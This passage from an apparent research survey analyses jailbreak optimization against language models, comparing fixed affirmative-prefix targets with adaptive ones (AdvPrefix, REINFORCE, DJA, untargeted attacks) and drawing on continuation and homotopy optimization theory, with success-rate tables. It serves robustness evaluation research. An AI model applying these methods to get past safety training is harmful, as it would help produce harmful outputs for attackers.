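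Asymmetrical adversarial training, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, is a full-scale example. It trains a separate detector for each class. In one version, the system picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers tested it with an attack that maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising every detector's score by the same amount improves this objective but doesn't change which class the system picks. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class relative to the others, and tried each wrong class in turn. Accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

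In the other version, an ordinary classifier picks the class, and only that class's detector has to accept the image. The designers' attack could optimize against a detector that did not affect the outcome. Targeting the same wrong class in both the classifier and the detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. The new attacks also tried each wrong class separately, which can help by itself, so targeting the same class in both may not account for the whole drop.

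Geisler and colleagues apply the argument to language models. A model can give the affirmative prefix and then decline, so the objective is inconsistent, and even an all-powerful optimizer might produce a failed attack. They also trace an attack on Llama 3 8B that used an adaptive target. The prefix became more likely at first, then less likely after the model's greedy response had turned harmful. An objective that measured only the prefix's likelihood would have scored those later steps as worse.

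This argument shows that a perfect search can fail, not that it usually does. A consistent objective always has a target gap of zero, but an inconsistent one can too. If prompt B in the earlier example produced the opening 65% of the time instead of 1%, a perfect optimizer would pick B and find all of the vulnerability, even though the objective would still be inconsistent because it ranks A above C. The target gap depends only on which prompt the objective ranks first. How often that prompt falls short of the one that exposes the most vulnerability, and by how much, is an empirical question.

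Replacing the fixed target doesn't guarantee consistency either. Geisler and colleagues' ideal objective is the expected harm score over all the model's responses, which equals the true probability of harm only if the judge's scores are accurate probabilities. In practice, they estimate it from at most four responses, only one of them drawn at random, and weigh each response's score against those of the others. The set of responses changes during the search, so the same loss value can mean different things at different steps. They acknowledge that the loss is not strictly consistent, but find that it tracks the attack's progress well.

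### Average, worst fixed and per-input vulnerability

So far $V$ has described a single request. A benchmark covers many, and its result depends on whether the attacker may use a different attack for each. Maloyan defines three measures for this situation. Let an attack $a$ be a rule that turns any request $x$ into a prompt, and let $I(a, x)$ be 1 if the model's response to that prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise. Average vulnerability is the success rate of an attack drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{A}$. Worst fixed vulnerability is the success rate of the single best attack in $\mathcal{A}$, used on every request. Per-input adaptive vulnerability lets the attacker choose the best attack for each request from a set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adap}}$. In order, they satisfy

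$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[I(a,x)] \;\le\; \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[I(a,x)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adap}}} I(a,x)\Big]$$

The left-hand step holds because an average over attacks can't exceed the best of them. The right-hand step holds because an attacker who can choose a different attack for each request can also use the best single attack every time, and so does at least as well as that attack.

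Suppose there are four requests and two attacks. One attack works only on the first two requests, and the other works only on the third. Picking an attack at random succeeds 37.5% of the time. Using the better attack on every request succeeds 50% of the time, and choosing the best attack for each request succeeds 75% of the time.

The ordering depends on two conditions. First, the random choice of attack must not depend on the request. In the same example, a "random" attacker who always happened to draw the right attack would average 75%, more than the better fixed attack. Second, the adaptive set must contain all the fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker who had only the second attack would succeed on 25% of requests, less than the better fixed attack. Maloyan also assumes deterministic decoding, such as greedy decoding, so each attack either works on a request or does not. The inequalities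 still hold if $I$ is a probability of harm, though the values may change.

In these definitions, "fixed" means that the attacker uses one attack on every request, not that the target output is fixed. A GCG search that runs separately for each request is therefore a per-input attack, even though its target, an affirmative prefix, never changes. The inequality shows only that tailoring prompts to individual requests can't lower the true maximum, not that adaptive targets find more failures than fixed ones.

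In practice, a single suffix shared across requests can succeed more often than separate searches for each request, as Zou and colleagues found on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of this difference may come from testing on different sets of requests. But a separate search could in principle have found the shared suffix, so if it failed on a request where the shared suffix succeeded, the failure came from the search and not from the model's robustness.

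## Continuation and homotopy methods in optimization

One cause of a search gap is a bad starting point. Local methods such as gradient descent move only to nearby points that improve the objective, so they stop at the first point with no better neighbour, even if much better points exist further away. Continuation methods try to avoid this by solving an easy problem first and then gradually turning it into the hard one. *Numerical Continuation Methods* (Allgower and Georg, 1990) traces the idea back at least to Poincaré and Klein in the 1880s.

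### From an easy problem to a hard one

Let $f$ be the function to minimize, and let $g$ be one that is easy to minimize. A homotopy is a continuous family of functions running from $g$ to $f$. Optimization papers usually call it $H(x,t)$, where $H$ stands for homotopy rather than harm and $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$H(x,0) = g(x), \qquad H(x,1) = f(x)$$

The simplest choice is a blend, $H(x,t) = (1-t)\,g(x) + t\,f(x)$.

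*Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization* (Dunlavy and O'Leary, 2005) describes a basic continuation method. The method starts at a minimum of $g$, increases $t$ a little, and runs an ordinary local search on the new function from the previous solution, which is called a warm start. It repeats these steps until $t$ reaches 1. If the minimum moves only slightly at each stage, each local search needs little computation.

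Path-following methods also try to guess where the solution will go. A predictor makes the guess and a corrector improves it. Keller (1986), in *Lectures on Numerical Methods In Bifurcation Problems*, compares several predictors. Reusing the previous solution gives an error roughly proportional to the step in $t$. Moving along the tangent to the path gives an error roughly proportional to the square of the step, which is much better for small steps. The tangent comes from the fact that the slope of $H$ in $x$ is zero at every minimum along the path. Differentiating that condition with respect to $t$ gives, in one variable,

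$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\partial^2 H/\partial x\,\partial t}{\partial^2 H/\partial x^2}$$

The usual corrector is Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature at a point to estimate where the slope will be zero.

### One function and two starting problems

The function $f(x) = x^4 - 4x^2 + x$ has two local minima, a deeper one at $x \approx -1.47$, where $f \approx -5.44$, and a shallower one at $x \approx 1.35$, where $f \approx -2.62$. Gradient descent from $x = 1$ moves right and stops at the shallower one.

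Now blend to $f$ from two different parabolas, following the minimum with small steps in each case:

| $t$ | Minimum on the path from $x^2$ | Minimum on the path from $(x-2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.88 | 1.52 |
| 0.50 | −1.30 | 1.42 |
| 0.75 | −1.42 | 1.38 |
| 1 | −1.47 | 1.35 |

The first path leads to the global minimum, and the second leads back to the point where plain descent stopped. Both parabolas are equally easy to minimize, so only the choice of path explains the different outcomes.

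The first blend is $t x^4 + (1-5t)x^2 + t x$. The last term tilts the function and moves its minimum left from zero. There is only one valley until $t = 2/7$, when a second appears at $x = 1/2$. By then the search has reached $x = -1$, and it stays in the first valley.

In the second blend the coefficient of $x$ is $5t - 4$, so the function tilts the other way until $t = 0.8$. The left valley doesn't exist until $t \approx 0.51$, when the search is already at 1.42. At $t = 0.8$ the two valleys are equally deep, with minima at about $-1.37$ and $1.37$, and after that the left one is deeper. The global minimum therefore jumps from right to left, although $H$ changes smoothly. The search stays on the right because it is still at a local minimum, and smaller steps would not change this.

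The first path also shows how a predictor improves the starting guess. Between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.6$, the minimum moves from −1.301 to −1.360. Reusing the old solution gives an error of 0.059, while following the tangent predicts −1.374, an error of 0.013. One Newton step from that prediction reduces the error to about 0.0002.

In one dimension it is easy to plot $H$ and see which parabola to use. For harder problems, *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) notes that there is no clear and principled guideline for constructing the family.

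### Folds and branch points

The implicit function theorem gives conditions for a smooth path to exist nearby. Suppose the slope of $H$ in $x$ is zero at some point, its derivatives are continuous, and its curvature there is not zero. Then for every slightly different $t$ there is exactly one nearby point where the slope is zero, and this point moves continuously with $t$. With many variables, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces the curvature and must be invertible.

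Keller also works out how large a step the theorem allows. Let $M$ be the size of the inverse of the curvature. When $M$ is large, the guaranteed step is roughly

$$\frac{1}{4M^2K_0K_1 + 2MK_2}$$

where the three constants $K$ bound how fast the slope and curvature change. If the function becomes ten times flatter at its minimum, the guaranteed step can shrink a hundredfold. At zero curvature the guarantee disappears.

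The path can be lost at a fold, where two solutions meet and vanish. Running the first blend backwards from $t = 1$ and $x = 1.35$ produces a fold. The right valley gets shallower until, at $t = 2/7$, its minimum meets the neighbouring maximum at $x = 1/2$. For smaller $t$ there is no solution nearby, and a warm-started descent slides to about $x = -1$. Dunlavy and O'Leary's method permits such jumps, but a method that must stay on the path gets stuck. Software often halves the step when the corrector fails, as SciML's *Continuation methods* documentation describes, but taking smaller steps does not get it past a fold.

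Keller's pseudo-arclength continuation gets past folds by measuring progress along the curve instead of in $t$. In this example, the curve turns back at the fold and follows the maximum to $x \approx 0.13$ at $t = 1$. This is useful for mapping all the solutions but not for finding a minimum at $t = 0$, which this curve never reaches.

Several paths meet at a branch point. Removing the $+x$ term from $f$ makes the first blend $t x^4 + (1-5t)x^2$, which has its minimum at $x = 0$ until $t = 0.2$. That point then becomes a maximum, and two new minima split off at $\pm\sqrt{(5t-1)/(2t)}$. Keller calls this a pitchfork. A search that is exactly at zero stays at the maximum because the slope there is zero, but a tiny rounding error would send it left or right.

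Restoring the $+x$ term removes the branch point and sends the path left. This remedy works generally. By Sard's theorem, if the equations are smooth enough, almost any small shift leaves solution curves that never cross or stop, so each curve either forms a closed loop or runs off to infinity. Such shifts do not remove folds, however, because a curve can turn back in $t$ without crossing anything.

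The strongest guarantee of reaching the global minimum applies to convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere. Suppose $f$ is convex and smooth, and the homotopy starts from a parabola centred on a point $x_0$. Dunlavy and O'Leary cite a proof that, for almost every $x_0$, a path of finite length leads from $x_0$ to the minimum of $f$. But every local minimum of a convex function is global, so ordinary descent would usually find it too. For other functions, their basic method guarantees only a local minimum.

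### What continuation gains in practice

An ordinary local solver failed on five of Dunlavy and O'Leary's 35 standard test problems. They ran continuation on those five from the same starting points, using 1 to 100 steps. It found the global minimum of one problem and did not improve the result on three. On the fifth, it reduced the value from about 500 million to 146, close to the true minimum of 88, but took 7,675 function evaluations compared with the local solver's 45.

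They then added random perturbations and followed several candidates at once. This version found the global minimum on all five problems, though on one it succeeded in only one run until they made the perturbations larger. On another problem it needed no intermediate stages, so its success there must have come from the perturbations rather than the homotopy.

In their test with 100 variables, the local solver succeeded from 20% of random starting points, using 35 evaluations per run. Four-step continuation succeeded from 43%, using 119 evaluations per run. Running the local solver from three random points would take about 105 evaluations, and at least one run would succeed about 49% of the time. The version of continuation with perturbations also has no clear advantage over restarts once evaluations are counted. The restarts had some help, because the starting points came from a region known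 to contain the answer.

Dunlavy and O'Leary's analysis suggests that continuation should do better than restarts when the desired minimum has a larger basin of attraction at the intermediate stages than at the end. A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a local method reaches it. In the blend from $x^2$, the left basin is the whole line until $t = 2/7$, but by the end it includes only points to the left of about 0.13. In the blend from $(x-2)^2$, the left basin doesn't exist for the first half of the path.

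A starting function that resembles the target can do worse than a simpler one. Dunlavy and O'Leary tested a wavy target function with two starting functions, a similar wavy one and a plain parabola. As the number of waves grew, the parabola did better. The wavy starting function's global minimum was far from the target's, with many local minima in between.

### Gaussian smoothing

Another way to build a homotopy is to blur the objective. Gaussian smoothing replaces the value at each point with an average over the surrounding points, giving nearby ones more weight:

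$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x + \sigma z)], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The width $\sigma$ starts large, which flattens small bumps, and shrinks to zero, which restores $f$. Each stage begins from the previous solution. For the quartic above, leaving out a constant,

$$f_\sigma(x) = x^4 + (6\sigma^2 - 4)x^2 + x$$

The smoothed function is convex when $\sigma$ is at least 0.82. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the minimum moves left, and the second valley appears only at $\sigma \approx 0.65$, when the search is at $x = -1$. Smoothing therefore finds the global minimum without anyone picking a parabola.

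Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, say that Gaussian continuation generally does not find a global minimum, though it often finds a better local minimum than gradient descent does. They prove a bound on the value at the end of the path, and the bound depends on a property of the problem that they call optimization complexity. Mobahi's *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) describes Gaussian smoothing as an optimal choice among infinitely many homotopies, but even an optimal choice can lead to a minimum that isn't global.

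Smoothing is particularly likely to hide narrow valleys. In one dimension, smoothing a Gaussian-shaped well of width $w$ with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ leaves $w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$ of its depth. If $\sigma$ is ten times $w$, about 10% of the depth remains in one dimension and 1% in two, and the fraction keeps falling as dimensions are added. The search can therefore follow a broad, shallow valley and miss a narrow, much deeper one. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (Gal, Wu Fung and Haber, 2026) changes the averaging so that points with low values count exponentially more, and reports strong results on high-dimensional test functions.

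Hazan and colleagues (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, prove that gradual smoothing works if two conditions hold at every smoothing scale $\delta$. When the scale is halved, some new minimum must lie within $\delta/2$ of the old one. The smoothed function must also curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere within $3\delta$ of its minimum. Together, these conditions ensure that each solution is a good starting point for the next stage.

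The quartic fails the second of these conditions at $\delta = 0.3$ because the required region extends onto the hump between the valleys, yet smoothing still finds its global minimum. *Stochastic Variance Reduction Gradient for a Non-convex Problem Using Graduated Optimization* (2017) calls the conditions so strong that they limit the method's range, and proposes weaker ones. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) analyzes a parabola with ripples and establishes the strong form of the conditions for ripple sizes below 0.5, where the function is already convex. A weaker form holds up to about 6.37, by which point the function has several valleys.

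### Why text is different

A prompt is a string of tokens, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. *Functional Homotopy* therefore gives the set of prompts the discrete topology, in which every set of prompts is open. A function is continuous if the inputs that map into any open set of outputs themselves form an open set, so every function of a prompt is continuous, even a loss that changes wildly with each token. The continuity of $H(x,t)$ therefore means only that the loss of each individual prompt changes continuously with $t$, and similar prompts can still have very different losses.

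Prompts are discrete, so moving from one to another is always a jump, and a continuous path of best prompts exists only if a single prompt is best from start to finish. Suppose one prompt has loss $t$ and another has loss $1-t$. The first is best until $t = 0.5$, and the second is best after that. The lowest loss changes continuously, but the prompt that achieves it switches abruptly. If the two prompts have no tokens in common, knowing the first may not help in finding the second. The quartic's global minimum also jumped, but each of its local minima moved smoothly.

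The implicit function theorem, Keller's step bounds, the convex guarantee and Hazan and colleagues' conditions all rely on slopes or curvature in $x$, so none of them applies directly to text, which is discrete. GCG computes gradients by treating tokens as points in a continuous space. The theorems could describe a path through that space, but most points on the path don't correspond to any text, and replacing them with real tokens can undo the improvement.

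Random search is guaranteed to eventually try the best prompt if every allowed prompt always has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of being tried. This guarantee is of no practical use because there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. An efficient general method is also unlikely to exist. *Functional Homotopy* proves that finding the best input is NP-hard if nothing is assumed about the model, so a method that was efficient in every case would also efficiently solve a large class of problems widely believed to have no efficient solution.

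### How long a successful prompt keeps working

An attacker doesn't need the best prompt, only one that is good enough. The sublevel set contains every prompt whose loss is at or below a threshold $a$:

$$S_a(t) = \{x : H(x,t) \le a\}$$

*Functional Homotopy* argues that these sets are very similar for neighbouring problems, but does not prove a bound on how much they differ. A simple bound follows from one assumption, that the loss of a given prompt changes at a rate of at most $L$ as $t$ changes:

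$$|H(x,s) - H(x,t)| \le L\,|s-t|$$

Suppose the prompt's loss at $t$ is at least $\delta$ below the threshold, so that $H(x,t) \le a - \delta$. Then for any $s$ within $\delta/L$ of $t$,

$$H(x,s) \;\le\; H(x,t) + L\,|s-t| \;\le\; (a-\delta) + \delta \;=\; a$$

The same prompt therefore still succeeds. With a margin $\delta$ of 0.3 and a rate $L$ of 2, it still succeeds after any step of up to 0.15. The proof doesn't involve comparing two prompts, so it works for text as well as numbers.

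However, the step can use up the whole margin. If the threshold is 1 and the prompt starts with a loss of 0.7, its loss after a step of 0.15 could be exactly 1. The prompt still succeeds, but the next guaranteed step has length zero. The search has to find a prompt with a lower loss before $t$ can safely change again.

If the search restores the full margin of 0.3 each time, seven steps are enough to get from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. If it restores only half of the previous margin each time, the safe steps are 0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and so on. These add up to 0.3, so the guarantee never extends beyond $t = 0.3$. In general, the margins at the start of each step must add up to at least $L$ for the guarantee to cover the whole path. The search might get further than the guarantee by luck, since $L$ is a worst-case rate.

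The proof does not ensure that the search can regain the margin. There may be no prompt with a low enough loss at the next stage, or there may be one that differs from the current prompt in every token and that the search never finds. The rate $L$ can also be hard to know in advance. For a simple blend, the loss of a prompt $x$ changes at the constant rate $f(x) - g(x)$, but computing this rate requires $f(x)$, which already shows whether the prompt works on the final problem. If the objective changes abruptly from one stage to the next, no finite $L$ bounds the rate of change.

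The threshold also applies to the loss rather than to harm. If $f$ is the loss for an affirmative prefix, continuation can reduce the search gap but does not change the target gap.

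## Attacks whose target follows the model's own responses

To reduce the target gap, an attack has to change its target. The smallest change is to replace the default affirmative prefix with one that suits the model under attack and keep it for the whole search. More adaptive attacks revise the target as the model's answers change.

### Choosing a better prefix in advance

Before proposing a new target, Zhu and colleagues looked at how attacks with the default prefix fail. They ran GCG against four open models and labelled 800 responses by hand. On every model, about 90% of the attacks failed, but for different reasons. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, and usually began with the prefix but then gave an answer that was incomplete, off-topic or unrealistic.

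They conclude that the default prefix has two faults. The first is that it is misspecified, meaning that making the prefix more likely does not make the attack more likely to succeed. As the loss fell, incomplete and unrealistic answers increasingly replaced outright refusals, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out a weak optimizer, the researchers wrote the prefix into the model's response themselves, which brings the loss to zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. This is good evidence that the objective is inconsistent, but weaker evidence about the size of the target gap, because a suffix that produces the prefix might also change what the model writes after it.

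The second fault is that the prefix is overconstrained, or needlessly hard to reach. Llama-3 tends to open its answers with "Here" and seldom with "Sure". When the researchers cut "Sure" from the target and reran GCG, the final loss was lower and the success rate higher. This fault can create a search gap if the optimizer runs out of steps before it makes the prefix likely, and it can add to the target gap if no allowed prompt makes the prefix likely.

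AdvPrefix, their replacement, collects candidate prefixes from models that other people have fine-tuned not to refuse. It then ranks each candidate $y$ by two criteria, one for each fault:

$$\text{score}(y) = 20 \log a(y) + \log P(y \mid x_0)$$

Here $a(y)$ is the share of harmful answers among 25 that the model writes when made to continue from $y$, and $x_0$ is the prompt before the search has changed it. The first term favours prefixes that lead to harmful answers, and the second favours prefixes that are easy to reach. Because the first term has a weight of 20, a prefix that doubles $a(y)$ scores higher even if it is up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less likely under $x_0$. The attack selects either the best prefix or a set of four and keeps that choice throughout the search.

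The researchers tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. Each cell below shows GCG's success rate with the default prefix, followed by its rate with a single chosen prefix.

| Model | 20-token suffix | 40-token suffix | Whole 40-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% → 24.0% | 26.1% → 38.6% | 42.1% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% → 54.6% | 16.4% → 69.7% | 14.1% → 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% → 45.0% | 16.5% → 53.5% | 47.0% → 58.9% |
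| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% → 42.0% | 9.5% → 51.0% | 7.4% → 51.2% |

The rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3 that Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract comes from the last column, where GCG writes the entire prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. The rise is smaller, but still large, in the more common suffix test.

The first column bears on the strong claim about fixed targets. Llama-2 and Llama-3 look equally robust with the default prefix, at 13.0% and 12.8%, but are 31 points apart with chosen prefixes. The default prefix therefore understated vulnerability by at least 11 points on one model and 42 on the other.

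The second column shows results with a longer suffix, which gives the optimizer more freedom and lets both kinds of prefix reach a lower loss. On the three newer models, the longer suffix raised the success rate by 9 to 15 points for the chosen prefixes but barely changed it for the default prefix (between −1.7 and +3.6 points). A target gap would produce this pattern, since better optimization doesn't help when the target is wrong. But on Llama-2 the default prefix's success rate doubled, so poor optimization was a large part of the problem there.

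Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models specifically on the default prefix, either to avoid it or to stop complying after giving it. This would explain why Gemma-2 starts to comply and then stops. It would also mean that tests with the default prefix become less informative with each generation of models trained against it.

Some of the improvement may have other causes. The researchers used the same judge, a version of Llama-3.1-70B with their own instructions, to choose the prefixes and to determine which attacks succeeded, though the relative gains held up under three other judges. Choosing prefixes also takes extra computation, which the default prefix did not get. When Geisler and colleagues ran the selection themselves, it took about five minutes per request on two high-end GPUs.

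Zhu and colleagues also found gains when they replaced GCG with AutoDAN, an optimizer that writes a prompt token by token and is unrelated to the genetic algorithm of the same name. The success rate rose from 5% to 78% on Llama-3 and by 9 to 16 percentage points on the other three models.

AdvPrefix's own target is fixed too, so these results count against the default prefix rather than against fixed targets in general.

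### Rewarding any harmful response

Geisler and colleagues go further and drop the chosen output. Their attack gives every response $y$ a harm score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, and looks for the prompt $\tilde{x}$ with the highest expected score:

$$J(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, R(y)$$

The score comes from a judge model that answers yes or no when asked whether a response is harmful. The attack converts the judge's preference for "yes" over "no" into a score that is above 0.5 exactly when the judge would answer "yes".

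No gradient passes from the judge back to the prompt, so the attack uses REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that is now common in reinforcement learning. The judge sees the original request and not the altered prompt, so the score of a given response stays the same when the prompt changes. Only the response's probability changes:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, R(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

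The second step uses the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, which makes the result an average over the model's own responses. A program can estimate this average by sampling some responses, having the judge score them, and computing the gradient of each one's log-probability. GCG already computes this kind of gradient for its prefix.

An estimate from a few samples is noisy. To reduce the noise, the attack compares each response's score with the average score of the others. With $K$ samples, this gives

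$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R(y_j)\Big]\nabla \log P(y_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

If the samples are independent, the subtraction leaves the average estimate unchanged. Probabilities sum to one, so $\nabla \log P$ averages to zero over the model's own responses, and its product with any independent number also averages to zero.

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The weights in square brackets are then about 0.87, −0.20, −0.33 and −0.33. The next step is meant to make the first response more likely and the other three less likely. The attack then samples new responses, and the weights change.

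The affirmative objective is a special case of this estimator. Suppose the sampler ignores the model and always returns the affirmative prefix $y^\star$, with a score of 1. With one sample and nothing subtracted from the score, the estimate is $\nabla \log P(y^\star \mid \tilde{x})$, the gradient that GCG normally uses. This is a biased estimate of $\nabla J$. The true gradient weights each response by its probability times its harm score, so a prefix with a one-in-a-million probability should hardly count, and likelier harmful responses should count for much more. The fixed target puts all the weight on the prefix, however the model's responses change.

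Removing the bias completely would make the attack useless at the start, when every sampled response is a refusal. Geisler and colleagues therefore bias the sampling on purpose. Their samples are the affirmative prefix, the model's most likely response, one random response and the most likely harmful response so far, if there is one. They score the prefix at no less than 0.5 and add an imaginary response scored 0.1 to each average.

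With these settings, when the model only refuses, the prefix has a weight of about 0.47 and each of the two refusals has a weight of −0.20. So the attack first optimizes toward the old fixed target and away from the model's current refusals. The target becomes properly adaptive once the model produces a harmful response.

The main experiment used 200 HarmBench requests. It kept GCG's standard budget and suffix length and changed only the objective and the parts of the search that depend on it. The researchers also tested a second optimizer, projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats the prompt as continuous and converts it back to tokens at each step.

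| Model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons. In some of the successful attacks, the model refused in its first few sentences and then answered the request, a pattern that an affirmative prefix could never match.

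The shortfall is again uneven. Llama 2 and Llama 3 differ by three points under GCG with the affirmative prefix and by 17 under REINFORCE. The weakest result is PGD on Llama 2, where the improvement from 17% to 22% is ten more requests out of 200 and could be partly chance.

The table also shows that not all of the improvement is a target gap. On Llama 3, PGD with the affirmative prefix succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with GCG's 35%. Both used the same kind of target, so the 22-point difference must come from the optimizers and from the text they could change. PGD could edit 25 tokens before the request and 25 after it. If a tester ran both optimizers with the affirmative prefix and kept the better result, REINFORCE's lead on Llama 3 would shrink from 38 points to 16. On Llama 2, the lead would still be 24 points, because GCG was the better optimizer for both objectives.

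REINFORCE also takes more computing time per step. On Llama 3, an ordinary GCG step took about 1.3 seconds, while a REINFORCE step took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, depending mainly on how long and harmful the responses were. REINFORCE therefore got more computation when both methods ran for the same number of steps. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps on a subset of 50 requests. REINFORCE still did better on Llama 3 for most running times, so extra steps alone did not close the gap.

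In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and scored the final responses. The PGD experiments used a different judge during the search, so a shared judge can't explain REINFORCE's gains there, which were 7 to 30 points on every model except Llama 2.

Geisler and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3 with prefixes chosen by AdvPrefix. This attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 35% for GCG with the default prefix and 73% for REINFORCE. A better fixed target therefore achieved nearly all of REINFORCE's improvement over the default. Starting REINFORCE from AdvPrefix's choice raised its success rate to 81%, so adaptivity still added 11 points over GCG with the same prefixes. On this model, at least, GCG with the default prefix understated vulnerability mostly because the prefix was poor, and less because the target was fixed.

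### Choosing a new target every round

Xiu and colleagues released Dynamic Target Attack in 2025 and later revised it as Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack (DJA). Each round starts by sampling at least 30 of the model's responses to the current prompt. A scorer based on GPT-4o rates them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. The attack discards repetitive text and responses below a harm threshold, then uses the first 20 tokens of the best remaining response as the target. It takes up to ten steps to reduce GCG's loss for that target, averaged over the 20 tokens. The default version also adds terms that favour fluent suffixes and discourage refusals. DJA is in effect a chain of short fixed-target searches, each with a target that the model has just produced.

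DJA takes its targets from responses the model has just given, based on the idea that these should be easier to make likely than a phrase the model never uses. But it samples those responses at a temperature of 2, which flattens the model's probabilities. A token that is normally 10,000 times likelier than another becomes only 100 times likelier, so the targets may still be rare under ordinary settings.

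Xiu and colleagues publish two runs on Llama-3-8B in which the targets change. In one, the first target was itself a refusal, despite the harm threshold. The model's answers then moved towards compliance, but in the second-to-last round it refused outright again. In round eight, the target was clearly harmful, and the model's answer was harmful too. A fixed-target search could have used the same target text from the beginning, but the attacker would have had to know that text in advance.

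The attack succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests against each of 40 open models. But the search had no limit on rounds and stopped only when it succeeded, so the 100% success rate is a poor measure of how the models differ. The number of rounds needed is more informative. The average was 13.68, and the maximum was 926, for a request to MiMo-7B-RL. On 30 of the 40 models, at least one request needed more than 30 rounds, and a tester who stopped at 30 would have recorded the model as resisting those requests.

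Long searches also get many chances to succeed by luck. DJA samples a fresh response after every round and counts the best one. Even if the prompt never improved and each response had an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful, 926 rounds would produce at least one harmful response about 99% of the time.

A second experiment limited every attack to 300 steps, which is 30 rounds for DJA. It compared DJA with attacks including I-GCG, which builds on GCG with a longer fixed target and a pre-optimized starting suffix, and COLD-Attack, which optimizes a continuous version of the suffix.

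| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 27% | 19% | 22% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 33% | 21% | 37% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 51% | 13% | 89% |
| I-GCG | 15% | 89% | 47% | 62% |
| REINFORCE | 27% | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| DJA | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

DJA averaged 98.8%, compared with 53.2% for I-GCG and 52.5% for REINFORCE. However, the Llama-3 results are hard to reconcile with earlier work. AdvPrefix and REINFORCE both did worse than plain GCG here, but far better than it in their original papers. The step limit may be responsible, since AdvPrefix normally runs for 1,000 steps, COLD-Attack for 2,000 and I-GCG for 500, and Geisler and colleagues ran REINFORCE for 500. The requests and the judge also differed. Whatever the reason, these rivals may have performed well below their best, so the table probably exaggerates DJA's advantage.

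DJA also differs from its rivals in ways besides the target. It starts with a very short suffix and lengthens it only when progress stalls, while its rivals always use 20 tokens. It also samples more responses when none of the first batch is harmful enough. The suffix length doesn't seem to give DJA an unfair advantage, since its suffixes on Llama-3 averaged only 3.16 tokens. Running time doesn't explain its lead over GCG either, since the whole Llama-3 test took DJA 3.7 hours and GCG 16.1. But COLD-Attack, whose optimizer is the closest to DJA's, took 1.7 hours and succeeded about a third as often. To isolate the effect of revising the target, a researcher would have to keep the first round's target throughout and leave the rest of DJA unchanged.

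The scorer is the most serious confound. The same GPT-4o ratings choose DJA's targets and decide whether any attack has succeeded, so DJA optimizes for the standard used to grade every method. The final score gives harmfulness a weight of 0.4 and the other four qualities 0.15 each, and 0.6 is enough to pass. A response with full marks for the other four qualities and zero for harmfulness would therefore pass. Such responses are probably rare, because an answer that fully carries out a harmful request is usually harmful. Xiu and colleagues also checked some verdicts by hand and found them reasonable.

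### Editing the model's refusal into a target

*Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, takes another approach to the same problem. It aims to maximize the judge's harm score for whatever response the model gives, and does so in two stages. The first stage takes the model's current response, usually a refusal, and uses the judge's gradients to edit it until the judge classifies it as unsafe. A similarity term keeps the edited text close to the original. The second stage changes the prompt to bring the model's output closer to the edited text. Both stages then repeat with the model's new response, so the target keeps changing.

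DJA's targets are responses the model has given, whereas an edited response may be one that no prompt can produce. Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two stages perfectly also solves the original problem if prompts and responses are continuous. Text is discrete, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a suitable prompt exists.

They tested the attack on six open models with a limit of 100 steps. They scored the results with GPTFuzzer, which had guided the search, and with HarmBench's classifier, which had played no part in it. On AdvBench, the attack's average success rate was 81% according to GPTFuzzer and 63% according to HarmBench's classifier, compared with 53% and 44% for COLD-Attack.

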